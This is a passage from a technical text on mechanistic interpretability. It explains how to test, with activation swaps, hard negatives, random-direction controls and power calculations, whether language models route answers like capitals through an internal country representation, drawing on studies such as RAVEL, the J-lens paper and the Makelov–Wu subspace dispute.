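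That is a single example, but Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a larger scale with word translation in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They ran prompts that translate the same word, such as "book", between several pairs of languages, and averaged the states at the last token of that word. They then inserted the average into a prompt that translates a different word, such as "lemon", from French to Chinese. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would mix those versions and the model couldn't use it.

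Llama 2 7B answered with the Chinese word for "book" when the replacement began at any layer up to 15 and continued through the final layer. When it began at layer 16 or later, the model answered "lemon", presumably because the last token had already received that information. Averaging the state over several language pairs improved translation compared with using a single pair. Six other models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, gave similar results. The experiment replaced whole states at a word that names the concept, so it supports a shared representation but doesn't show that a single direction captures it.

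Spanish is a better choice than French for testing the capital question in a new language, because "France" is spelled the same in French and English. In "La capital del país donde se encuentra Lyon es", a swap from France to Italy should change the answer from "París" to "Roma", even though the English words "France" and "Italy" appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers have to choose the answer tokens again for each language and confirm that the unedited model answers correctly.

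### When a readout fails on a new sentence

So far, the readouts have worked in the new setting. If a France probe works well on one sentence and fails on another, the model may still represent the country in the second. Merin's copied digit, which an ordinary probe mostly missed, shows that a probe can miss something the model represents.

In one study, Merin used a probe at the last token of word problems to try to read the last digit of the largest number in the question. Its accuracy was 40.8%, the same as always guessing the most common digit. Merin then took 77 questions and made sets of ten copies that differed in only one digit. Any difference between the copies' later states must come from that digit.

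The ordinary probe identified the digit with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27 on kinds of question it had not seen. Merin then subtracted the average state of each set of ten copies and trained the same type of probe on what was left. This raised the accuracy to an average of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and to 0.92 to 0.97 in Ouro-1.4B. The digit changed the state much less than the differences between questions did. The ordinary probe identified the numbers almost perfectly when prompts differed only in their numbers, as in bare additions.

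More training data narrowed the gap between ordinary probes and matched prompts but did not close it. With 45,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 0.31 in Ouro-2.6B and 0.52 in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.79 and 0.86 for matched prompts. Training data closer to the test questions might have narrowed the gap further.

For countries, the equivalent test is to put cities from many countries into the new sentence, subtract the average state for that sentence, and try the readout again. Using cities that were not in the probe's training data makes it harder for the probe to succeed just by matching names. This test can show that the country is represented in the model's states for the new sentence, but it can't read the country from a single new prompt, because computing the average requires the whole set. The swap doesn't depend on the probe's accuracy, so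 it is worth running on the new sentence even if the ordinary probe fails there.

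## Hard negatives and control interventions

Mediation also predicts when a swap should fail to produce the new answer. Replacing France with Italy should change the capital the model gives for Lyon's country, but it shouldn't make the model answer "Rome" to every question. A hard negative is a prompt or edit that closely resembles the successful cases but shouldn't move the model towards the target answer if mediation holds. Researchers also need control interventions on the prompts where the swap works. They replace the country edit with a similar edit that doesn't target the country, and measure how much of the effect remains.

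### Five hard negatives for the country swap

| Hard negative | Prompt | Edit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another city in the same country | The usual Lyon prompt | Copy the country subspace from the Marseille prompt | Paris |
| A country that the prompt mentions but doesn't need | "Keiko lives in Japan. The capital of the country where the city of Lyon is located is" | Replace Japan with Italy | Paris |
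| A question about the city that doesn't depend on its country | "The river that flows through the city of Lyon is the" | Replace France with Italy | Rhône |
| A third country | The usual Lyon prompt | Replace France with Japan | Tokyo, with little gain for Rome |
| A position where the country is readable but unused | The usual Lyon prompt | Replace France with Italy at the last token only | Paris |

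The same-country case applies only to edits that copy from a partner prompt, because a coordinate swap needs two different countries. If copying from Marseille moves the model away from "Paris", the edit is either damaging the state or copying something besides the country. In Merin's pilot on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the whole state with that of another city in the same country left the answer unchanged in 99% of prompts. This case can't detect a direct link from city to capital, because such a link would also lead from Marseille to Paris.

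Researchers should first change the irrelevant country in the text, from "Keiko lives in Japan" to "Keiko lives in Italy". If the unedited model then answers "Rome", the sentence is affecting its answer and the item is a poor negative. Irrelevant information can reach the last token, as the colour word did in Merin's matched prompts, without affecting the answer. When Merin varied the number in an added sentence such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches", the first token of Ouro-1.4B's answer changed in at most 2.6% of the sets of prompts. If replacing the Japan direction with the Italy direction produces "Rome", the Italy direction may be promoting its capital wherever it appears, without the model looking anything up for Lyon.

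The river question needs its own check that the answer can change. Replacing Lyon's whole state with that of Toulouse should change "Rhône" to "Garonne" but leave "Paris" unchanged, since both cities are in France. The country swap should change "Paris" but leave "Rhône" unchanged. If both predictions hold, the river answer stayed the same under the country swap even though an edit at that position could have changed it. Lyon's continent would be a bad control question because the continent follows from the country.

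A grid of results helps to test third countries, with the country in the prompt as the row and the inserted country as the column. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents one for each of its questions. In the country grids, 42 of the 48 swaps succeeded, and the answer changes from column to column to match the inserted country. An edit that favoured one capital would give the same answer in every column.

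Researchers can use the map of whole-state patches to choose the readable but unused position. If replacing the entire state there has no effect but a small edit to the country representation produces "Rome", the edit is probably creating an effect that doesn't occur in normal runs.

### Controls for the edit itself

Random directions show how much an edit of a given size changes the answer regardless of its content. The coordinate swap moves the state by a distance of

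$$|c_s-c_t|\,\lVert v_s-v_t\rVert,$$

which is 1.97 in the earlier three-number example. The control should move the state by the same distance in a random direction, at the same layers and positions. One random direction may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless, so researchers should try several. If the real direction were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random draws.

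Cho and colleagues also removed the part of the random direction that overlapped with the direction they were testing. This makes little difference in a large model, because two random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

The success rate for random directions depends heavily on the task. It was very low in the Concept Lens swaps described earlier, but not in the experiments in *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The prompts gave an object two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting, and later mentioned the cup without specifying the real or the painted one. The researchers tried to make Qwen2.5-3B switch from the real colour to the painted one.

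| Edit in Qwen2.5-3B | Switched to the alternative colour |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 58% |
| Difference between average states | 58% |
| One learned direction | 88% |
| Two learned directions | 97% |
| Four or more learned directions | 100% |

Without the random control, the 58% for the difference of means would look like moderate success. With only two plausible colours, many kinds of disturbance could push the model from one to the other. Random edits should succeed much less often in a capital test with 25 possible answers, unless researchers count any drop in "Paris" as a success.

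A random direction may also be too weak a control, because the model may be less sensitive to it than to the directions it normally uses. In a separate experiment on how models describe experience, Gurnee and colleagues took control directions from the model's own states on unrelated text and from sparse autoencoder features. They made each control edit the same size as the real edit at every layer and position. The same approach would work for countries, using states from text unrelated to geography.

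A stricter control is to swap two other concepts from the same category. In the Lyon prompt, researchers could replace Peru with Kenya. A plain coordinate swap would do almost nothing, because the state contains little of either country, so they would have to enlarge the edit to match the size of the France-to-Italy swap. The enlarged edit might well lower "Paris" and raise "Nairobi", since it adds a country to the state, but it shouldn't favour "Rome". So the France-to-Italy swap should raise Rome's logit relative to the other capitals by much more than this control does.

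The next control copies only the representation of the input word. If replacing the representation of "Lyon" with that of "Milan" changes the answer as often as the country edit does, the supposed country direction may just be a name direction. The last control, the whole-state patch, is a positive control because it should change the answer wherever later layers use any part of that state.

### Merin's clamp on 1,038 cities

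Merin's two-hop test combines most of these controls. Merin paired each of the 1,038 cities that passed the filtering described earlier with a city in another country, then copied part of the model's internal state for the second city into its run on the first.

To find the part that represents the country, Merin computed a difference of means for each of the 25 countries. These 25 vectors add up to zero, so they span a 24-dimensional subspace. Merin computed a separate subspace at each layer and position. Merin split the cities into two halves and, for each city, used the subspace computed from the half that didn't include it.

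The average for a country can contain traces of its cities' names. Names give some clues to the country, and a classifier that used only the input embeddings of the name's tokens identified the country for 38% of cities, where guessing gives 4%. Merin therefore averaged those embeddings by country in the same way to get a second subspace, $C$, and removed its directions from the country subspace, $U$. With the basis vectors of each subspace as the columns of its matrix, this amounts to

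$$U_o=\operatorname{orth}\bigl((I-CC^{\top})U\bigr),$$

where $\operatorname{orth}$ makes the remaining columns perpendicular and gives them length one. The removal kept 99% of the country subspace. Merin then used a subspace clamp to set the $U_o$ part of the state to the partner's values after layers 8, 12 and 16, and repeated the edit with other subspaces and with the whole state.

| What Merin replaced | New capital, edit at the city's last token | New capital, edit at the prompt's last token |
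|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 84.9% | 0% |
| Country subspace | 79.3% | 0% |
| Country subspace without the name's code | 78.9% | 0% |
| Name's code only | 0% | 0% |
| Random subspace | 0% | 0% |

Removing the name's code from the country subspace reduced the effect by less than half a percentage point, and replacing only that code changed nothing, so a copied name can't explain the result. At the prompt's last token, where the country can be read out but the model doesn't use it, no edit made the model answer with the other capital.

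Merin fixed the order of the checks and the thresholds given earlier before running the test. First, the whole-state patch had to count as "used" at the city's token and "unused" at the last token by those thresholds. Then the answer had to stay the same for pairs of cities from the same country. In those pairs, the country edit changed the answer no more often than the random edit did, and the interval for the difference extended 0.3 points either side of zero. The result for the country subspace counted only after these checks passed. Its gain over the random edit was far above the required 10 percentage points.

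A practice run with random subspaces in place of all the learned ones also exposed a rounding error that gave some subspaces 25 dimensions. Merin could fix it before seeing any real results.

The random control is weaker than the table suggests because it matched the country subspace in number of dimensions but not necessarily in the size of the edit. In a 3,584-dimensional space, a random 24-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 1% of the squared distance between two states, so the edit would be only about 8% as long as a whole-state patch. The country edit was probably larger. The third-country comparison partly compensates for this, because Merin chose among all 25 capitals when scoring the answer, and a larger but meaningless edit would rarely pick the partner's capital. But because that scoring considers only capitals, it would miss an edit that made "the" more likely than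 any of them.

Merin also took the country part from people's names and inserted it at the city's token. The model then gave the capital of the person's birth country in 52% of cases, compared with 76% when Merin inserted the whole state. Merin had derived the subspace from cities alone, so cities and people seem to share at least part of the model's code for a country.

### When the copy explains the effect

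Removing the copied input made almost no difference for cities, but it changed the conclusion in an arithmetic test on the same model. Each problem had two steps, such as $b=2+3$ and then $a=1+b$. The model wrote both results in short form, such as "b = 5, a = 6". Merin wanted to know whether the model had already computed $b$ by the last token of its equation in the question, the digit 3.

Replacing the directions for $b$ at that token made the model later write the partner problem's value of $b$ in 30% of pairs. Because $b$ depends on the digit at that token, states grouped by the value of $b$ also differ in the digit, so the replacement could have this effect even if the model had not yet computed the sum. After Merin removed the digit's code from the directions for $b$, the effect fell to 2%. Replacing only the digit's code changed the written $b$ in 96% of pairs, the same rate as replacing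 the whole state.

The model could therefore have received a different digit and done the sum later. The remaining 2% was slightly above the random control, so the result fell into the "unclear" range and doesn't rule out a weak early sum.

### When a failed edit is informative

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. It depends on how many pairs researchers test, how well their directions capture the concept, and whether later layers read from the edited position.

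The number of pairs is the easiest part to work out. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting $p$ to 2% and requiring this chance to be at most 2.5% gives

$$n\ge \frac{\log 0.025}{\log 0.98}\approx 183.$$

With no successes in 183 independent pairs, the upper end of a 95% interval falls just below 2%, the threshold for calling a concept unused. Pairs that share a country are not independent, so a test that includes them would need more than 183. A few prompts are not enough for a hard negative, even if all of them behave as predicted.

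Testing more pairs doesn't help if the edit is made where it can't affect the answer. Merin looked for a running total in Ouro-1.4B at the end of sentences such as "Her friend gave her 13 more stickers." Replacing the total's directions there had no effect in 2,000 pairs, which met the preset standard for "unused". But replacing the whole state at every end-of-sentence token changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the number's own token changed it in 91%. The model takes the number directly from that token, so this test can't show whether it also formed a total at the end of the sentence.

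The positive control should also resemble the case being tested. In the written arithmetic problems, replacing $b$ one token before the model wrote it changed the written value in 61% of pairs. Replacing it on the digit the model had already written changed the next calculation, four tokens later, in 81%. These controls show that the method can detect strong signals nearby, but it might still miss a weak representation whose effect appears much later.

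To test that, Merin trained five small six-layer transformers on a task with a known intermediate value. Each prompt contained a sum or difference of two numbers, then a semicolon, six filler tokens, a third number and an equals sign. The model had to look up the first result in a fixed table and add the third number, with all arithmetic modulo 23. It never wrote the intermediate result $s$. Distributed alignment search found a representation of $s$ at the semicolon, eight tokens before the answer.

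The clamp detected the use of $s$ at the semicolon in all five models, with gains of 60 to 98 percentage points over a random subspace. It detected no use of $s$ at the filler tokens, even though a classifier could read $s$ there with 63 to 100% accuracy. It also detected no use of $s$ in five comparison models trained on a similar task that didn't require $s$.

Merin then made the signal harder to find by adding noise to the states used to fit the directions, without changing the model's computation. Without the noise, $s$ accounted for 32 to 47% of the variance left after removing the inputs and the answer. The table shows how many of the five models passed the "used" threshold at the original strength and after the noise cut this share to 0.5%.

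| Inputs removed from the directions for $s$ | Share of those directions kept | Detected at original strength | Detected at a share of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Second number | 55–67% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| First and second numbers | 26–44% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Removing the copied inputs can cause a false null result. In one model, the clamp moved the answer in 97% of pairs when Merin left the copies in, but it counted as having no effect when Merin removed both numbers. The representation of $s$ shared directions with the inputs, so removing the inputs also removed much of $s$.

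This helps to interpret the earlier fall from 30% to 2%. That removal kept 75 to 85% of the directions for $b$, more than in the small models where the clamp still worked, so lost power is less likely to explain the fall. When the larger model had to answer without writing $b$, removing the copied digit and the answer's code cut the effect from 28–35% to 1–3%. But only 35 to 54% of the directions survived, and Merin draws little from that result. Any country test that removes the city's name should also report what percentage of the directions survives. Even with that percentage, the small models show only what happens when the measurement is noisy, because $s$ remained strong inside them.

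A control can also be so similar to the real edit that it hides the effect. In Ouro, Merin compared the directions for $a+b$ with those for $a-b$. In the equivalent comparison on the small models, in the setting closest to Ouro's, the real edit beat a random subspace by 73 to 90 points but beat the directions for the other operation by at most 15, because this control moved the answer about as often as the real edit did. In the capital test, a swap to Spain could remove "Paris" just as well as a swap to Italy, so it is a useful control only if researchers measure the gain for "Rome".

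### Questions that should ignore the swap

Researchers can also keep the edit the same and test it on tasks it shouldn't affect. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the Spanish-to-French swap described at the start, which they applied across the tokens of the question. The table shows how the swap affected a wider set of tasks.

| Task for a Spanish passage | Before the swap | After swapping Spanish for French |
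|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model had relied on the edited representation for the whole passage, it should no longer have detected the change in language, but it still did.

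Across eight passages, the swap redirected the model's answers on the naming and inference tasks in essentially every trial and had little effect on the other two tasks. General damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model still wrote fluent text and gave coherent answers.

Eight passages are few for a claim of no effect, since zero changes in eight independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 37%. The swap also covered the question but not the passage, and a model can continue a passage by attending to the passage itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this representation isn't needed for continuation, but weaker evidence about other representations of the language. A second edit that did change the language of the continuation would be a useful positive control.

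The character-counting experiment described earlier, which used 11 passages, also included a task in which exchanging the forties for the sixties did not change where the model broke its own lines. But number words were almost entirely absent from the J-lens readout during this task, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange, and its failure is less informative than the failure with Spanish.

Steele and colleagues found two edits that each change one of a model's answers without changing the other. The model had to report an object's colour and use a rule to decide who should receive the object. Editing a subspace trained to control the reported colour changed the report every time but never changed the recipient. Editing a second subspace, trained to control the recipient, did the reverse. So when one edit leaves an answer unchanged, the other edit shows that this answer can change. In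 the language experiment, the equivalent would be one edit that changes only the famous author and another that changes only the language of the continuation.

### RAVEL and its later use

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines positive cases and hard negatives in a single benchmark. It contains facts about several kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The goal is to find a part of the model's state that controls one of these attributes without affecting the others.

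For example, researchers can give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the continent part of its state with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If they make the same replacement with the prompt "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". The sentence about Tokyo can be as simple as "Tokyo is a large city", which doesn't prompt the model to supply an attribute. Using such sentences in the capital test would make it less likely that the partner's state already contains the finished answer.

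The cause score is the share of trials in which the chosen attribute takes the partner's value. The isolation score is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause}+\text{Isolation}).$$

An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. A perfect whole-state patch between two cities that differ in every attribute has a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Both get an overall score of 50%, so a result near 50% shows no selective control. Researchers need to report both scores separately to tell which kind of failure occurred.

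Huang and colleagues used one data split to test new cities and another to test new wordings. On Llama2-7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others. They warn that a perfect score may be impossible if the model doesn't store the attributes separately. A city's country also determines its continent, so an edit that changed Paris's country to Japan but kept its continent as Europe would make the two attributes inconsistent.

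Later work has used RAVEL mainly to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) learns which features to copy from one city to another, then averages the cause and isolation scores. *C²R* (2026) uses the same measure and finds that a new way of training sparse autoencoders performs about as well as the standard one. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) compares three methods at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Their scores for the country attribute range from 39% to 63%, and two of the three stay within 2 points of 50% from layer 24 onwards.

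Using *MIB*, a broader benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also found that distributed alignment search was the best method for locating a chosen variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the unprocessed coordinates of the model's state.

RAVEL's definition of success doesn't fully match what mediation predicts. In the example from *SAEBench*, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. But in the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, replacing France with China was supposed to change the language as well, and it did. Their prompts were about the language people speak in France, while RAVEL's are about the language of a city, which the model might have learned separately from the city's country. In the capital test, the swap should change how the model completes "the official language of the country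 where the city of Lyon is located is". Mediation through the country doesn't firmly predict whether the completion of "People in Lyon speak" should change, so that prompt shouldn't count as a hard negative.

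## Other explanations for a successful swap

A country swap can pass all these controls even if the model doesn't normally look up the capital from the country. For example, the vector for a country may already contain its capital, or the edit may make the model use a computation that it doesn't use when unedited. The best evidence on these possibilities comes from two experiments on two-hop questions and an older dispute about editing subspaces.

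### The swap on 50 two-hop prompts

The main evidence that a swap can redirect an unstated step comes from 50 two-hop prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues swapped each intermediate step for a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success if the new answer ranked first.

| Model | Successful swaps | Approximate 95% interval for 50 prompts |
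|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 40–67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 56–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 56–81% |

The intervals overlap, so these figures are only weak evidence that swaps work better in larger models. They are much stronger evidence against general damage, because a damaged model would rarely rank the predicted answer above every other token. But the success rate alone doesn't show how the edit produced that answer.

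### The vector may already contain the answer

If the J-lens vector for France includes some of the direction for Paris, and the vector for China includes some of the direction for Beijing, swapping the country vectors would also swap the capitals. The model could then answer "Beijing" without working out the capital from the country.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers directly, such as 8 for 6 in the spider prompt, and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. A little algebra shows why this is a sensible test. Let $f$ and $c$ be directions for the two countries, and $p$ and $q$ directions for Paris and Beijing, all perpendicular and of length one. If the country vectors contain the capitals, we can write

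$$v_{\text{France}}=af+bp,\qquad v_{\text{China}}=ac+bq.$$

If the state contains $k$ units of the France vector, swapping the countries changes it by

$$k(v_{\text{China}}-v_{\text{France}})=ka(c-f)+kb(q-p).$$

The state contains $kb$ units of Paris and none of Beijing, so swapping the capitals changes it by $kb(q-p)$, which is exactly the capital part of the country swap. If only that part mattered, the two swaps would work equally well at every layer. But swapping the concept (here, the country) took effect earlier than swapping the answer (the capital), by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth.

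This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but the comparison covers only successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, and a median can hide individual prompts on which the vector does contain the answer. The comparison also relies on the J-lens vector for "Paris" to find the capital. If the France vector contains Paris in some other form, swapping the J-lens vectors for the capitals would miss it.

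Neel Nanda considers a related explanation in his invited review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A model might represent a general "Frenchness" that would give France when combined with a direction for countries and Paris when combined with a direction for capitals. Given a prompt about the country that makes champagne, the model could work out "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them, with no second lookup. Swapping France for China would still produce "Beijing", because the swap would replace the Frenchness.

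Nanda thinks this is unlikely in the Claude models. If France and Paris both worked through Frenchness, swapping either should be about equally effective, but in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate was clearly more effective than swapping the answer. In his own experiments on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, however, swapping the intermediate had a weak effect on two-hop questions, and swapping the answer "strictly dominate[d]" it. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, which may be related simply through a shared quality like Frenchness.

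That is a problem for the running example, because this objection may be most plausible for facts like capitals. The depth comparison on Claude can't rule out the objection for another model, so researchers need to repeat the comparison on the model they are testing.

### Measuring the answer in the swap vector

There is also a more direct check. Whatever an edit adds to the residual stream at the last token stays in the sum that reaches the unembedding, unless later layers cancel it. We can therefore calculate how much the added vector raises Beijing's logit by itself. If $\Delta$ is the total of the vectors that the swap adds at the last token, this direct contribution is

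$$D_{\text{Beijing}}=(u_{\text{Beijing}}-\bar u)^{\top}\,\frac{g\odot\Delta}{s}.$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average row of the unembedding, so the result is relative to the average logit. The final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned amount $g$ and divides the state by its size $s$, which we take from the edited run. In the earlier invented example, a successful swap raised Beijing's logit from 12 to 15. If $D_{\text{Beijing}}$ were 0.4, the vector itself would account for about 13% of that rise, and later layers would have produced the rest. If it were 2.5, the vector itself would account for most of the rise, so the swap would be little evidence of a lookup.

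An edit limited to the city's token doesn't contribute directly to the output logits, because the model computes its answer from the last token. But attention could still copy a hidden "Beijing" component to the last token, and later layers could convert a component that doesn't yet resemble the output word into one that does. A small direct contribution is therefore evidence against a hidden "Beijing" component, but doesn't rule one out.

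Researchers can test for such a component by removing the part of the swap vector that lies in the plane of the J-lens vectors for Paris and Beijing, rescaling what remains to the original length, and running the swap again. If the model still answers "Beijing", the removed part wasn't necessary. If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the vectors for France and Paris may share information about the country that a real lookup would use.

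A cleaner solution is to use answers that the vector can't contain. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the model sees a series of choices between A and B that ends in A, is told that the last outcome made it happy or sad, and has to choose again. The J-lens shows words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the final full stop, and swapping these strategies between the prompts flips the choice in both directions. "Repeat" means A only because the previous choice was A, so we wouldn't expect a general vector for repeating to contain that letter. Nanda found this example especially convincing. But it is a single scenario with only two possible answers, so random edits of the same size would be an important control.

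For countries, the prompt could define arbitrary codes: "The code for France is 7 and the code for China is 4. The code for the country where the city of Lyon is located is". If swapping France for China changes the answer from 7 to 4, the 4 can't have come from the China vector itself. The edit should apply only to the second sentence, because swapping the countries in the first as well could also swap their codes and cancel the effect.

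### Another part of the representation may do the work

A J-lens vector captures only part of how the model represents a concept. In the 90-prompt experiment described earlier, Gurnee and colleagues used varied questions to compute a difference-of-means direction for each intermediate. They therefore split each direction into a part that J-lens vectors could reconstruct and a remainder. The first part combined 25 J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights and typically explained only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance.

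| What the researchers swapped | New answer ranked first | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's own J-lens vector | 60% | 50–70% |
| The part built from 25 J-lens vectors | 61% | 51–70% |
| The remainder | 28% | 20–38% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 6% | 3–13% |

The small part built from J-lens vectors worked as well as the original swap, while the much larger remainder worked less than half as often. In the last row, the researchers held the coordinates for the 25 vectors, and for the concept's own name, at their values from the unedited run. The low success rate in that row suggests that the remainder works mostly through the J-lens directions.

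This pattern was sharper when the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. With all edits scaled to the same size, the part built from J-lens vectors brought the replacement item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Holding the J-lens coordinates fixed reduced the remainder's effect to zero.

So there is little sign that the remainder strongly affects the answer without going through the J-lens directions. However, some of this contrast is expected, because the J-lens picks directions for their effect on the model's output. The 25 vectors could also include the answer or words close to it, although varying the questions should reduce that risk. Finally, holding up to 26 coordinates fixed might interfere with more than the country. A capital test could check for this by holding the same number of unrelated coordinates fixed and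 seeing whether ordinary swaps still work.

### The edit may activate a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a way for an edit to produce exactly the right answer through a route that is normally inactive. They combine two perpendicular directions:

$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}}+v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the two prompts but does not affect later layers. The activation along the dormant direction is the same for both prompts, but changing it would change the output. When researchers copy the amount of $v$ from one prompt to the other, the difference along the disconnected direction determines the size of the edit, and the part of the edit along the dormant direction changes the answer.

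For example, suppose a network has three hidden units, with values $(x,0,x)$ for an input $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first unit is not connected to the output. The second is connected but always 0 in normal runs, so the output comes entirely from the third. Now suppose we run the network on 1 and replace part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from a run on 5.

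| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, copying the third unit from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, copying along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two states differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, so the copy in the last row adds $(2,2,0)$. This changes the output to $2\times2+1=5$, even though the third unit keeps its original value. Judged by the output alone, this edit is as successful as copying the unit that carries the signal.

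Makelov and colleagues also found this in GPT-2, using sentences that mention two people and have the model name the one who receives something. With distributed alignment search, they found a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are common inside MLP layers, because many directions in an MLP's hidden layer have no effect on its output. For factual recall, they showed that patching along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights. This may explain why other researchers could change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

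Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that the supposed illusions are real facts about how networks represent information. In the small network, we can split the normal output into three contributions: $x$ from the direction $(1,1,0)$, $-x$ from the direction $(1,-1,0)$, and $x$ from the third unit. On this view, the network copies its input in two ways, and one of them is normally cancelled. Makelov and colleagues accept that pairs of directions like this could exist and cancel in a real model, but find it implausible that almost every MLP layer on such a path would contain a meaningful pair.

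In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticize the original paper's test for illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that the next step ignores, then checks whether patching along the rest still works. When they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, only 20% of the effect survives, compared with 40% for the misleading direction. The test would therefore favour the misleading direction.

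However, this counterexample depends on leaving the surviving part of each direction shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales that part, and they expect rescaling to make the problem worse. But if we rescale it and run the patch, the output is 5 for both directions, so the rescaled test can't distinguish between them in such a small network.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. Edits inside the MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 answers 91.6% of the original questions correctly. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured the drop in logit difference, which can be large even when the answer rarely changes.

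The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace edits. In the same GPT-2 task, they use distributed alignment search to find a direction they consider faithful, and they support this with experiments on how the model computes and uses that direction. They also say edits to the residual stream are less prone to the problem. Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common inside MLP layers and that researchers need to think carefully about geometry.

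For a country swap, the danger depends on how researchers found the direction. Distributed alignment search looks for anything that changes the answer, so it can easily combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. A difference of means can also include disconnected directions, because it doesn't take the model's output into account. A J-lens vector can't include a completely disconnected direction $n$. Nudging the state along $n$ has no effect on the final state, so $J_\ell n=0$, and therefore

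$$v_{\text{France}}^{\top}n=u_{\text{France}}^{\top}J_\ell n=0.$$

This rules out the exact construction for J-lens swaps, but a looser version remains possible. One part of the France vector might vary between prompts and affect something unrelated, such as spelling, while another part is normally inactive but can change which capital the model names. To check for this, researchers can collect unedited states for many countries, find the directions in which those states vary, and limit the swap to those directions. If the new capital still ranks first, a normally inactive direction is a less likely explanation.

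### Unusual states and parallel routes

An edited state may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and the later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. But it is hard to judge an edit only by whether the resulting state is unnatural, because nearly any edit that changes only one part of a state creates some mismatch. In the small network, real states always have the form $(x,0,x)$. The misleading edit breaks this form by giving $(3,2,1)$, but copying only the third unit also breaks it, giving $(1,0,5)$.

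It is still useful to measure how unusual the edited state is. Researchers can compute its distance to the nearest unedited state at the same layer and position, and compare that with the usual distance between neighbouring unedited states. If swaps succeed only when the edited state is far from all unedited states, they provide little evidence about normal runs.

Inserting a concept can also have a different effect from changing one that the model has computed. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated many of the J-lens experiments on two models that run the same layers several times. In one of them, Huginn, edits to content the model had computed redirected its reports about that content 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never reported a concept that the researchers had inserted. Swapping a concept that is already present is therefore a better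 test of mediation than adding one to an unrelated state.

A swap may also work as intended even if the unedited model gets much of its answer by a parallel route. As described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. A strong enough swap could overcome such a shortcut, so even a 100% success rate wouldn't rule one out.

To test whether the city affects the answer without going through the measured country representation, researchers can change the city and keep the country fixed. They run the prompt about Wuhan but hold the country part of the state at its values from the Lyon prompt, at every position and layer where the model might use it. Suppose the logit difference between Paris and Beijing is 6 for Lyon and −5 for Wuhan, as in the earlier example. If it is 4 for Wuhan with the country held at France, changing the city has still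 moved it by 2 of the 11 points. This remaining effect could come from a direct link between Wuhan and Beijing. It could also come from information about China that lies outside the edited directions, so it is best to repeat the test with a larger country subspace.

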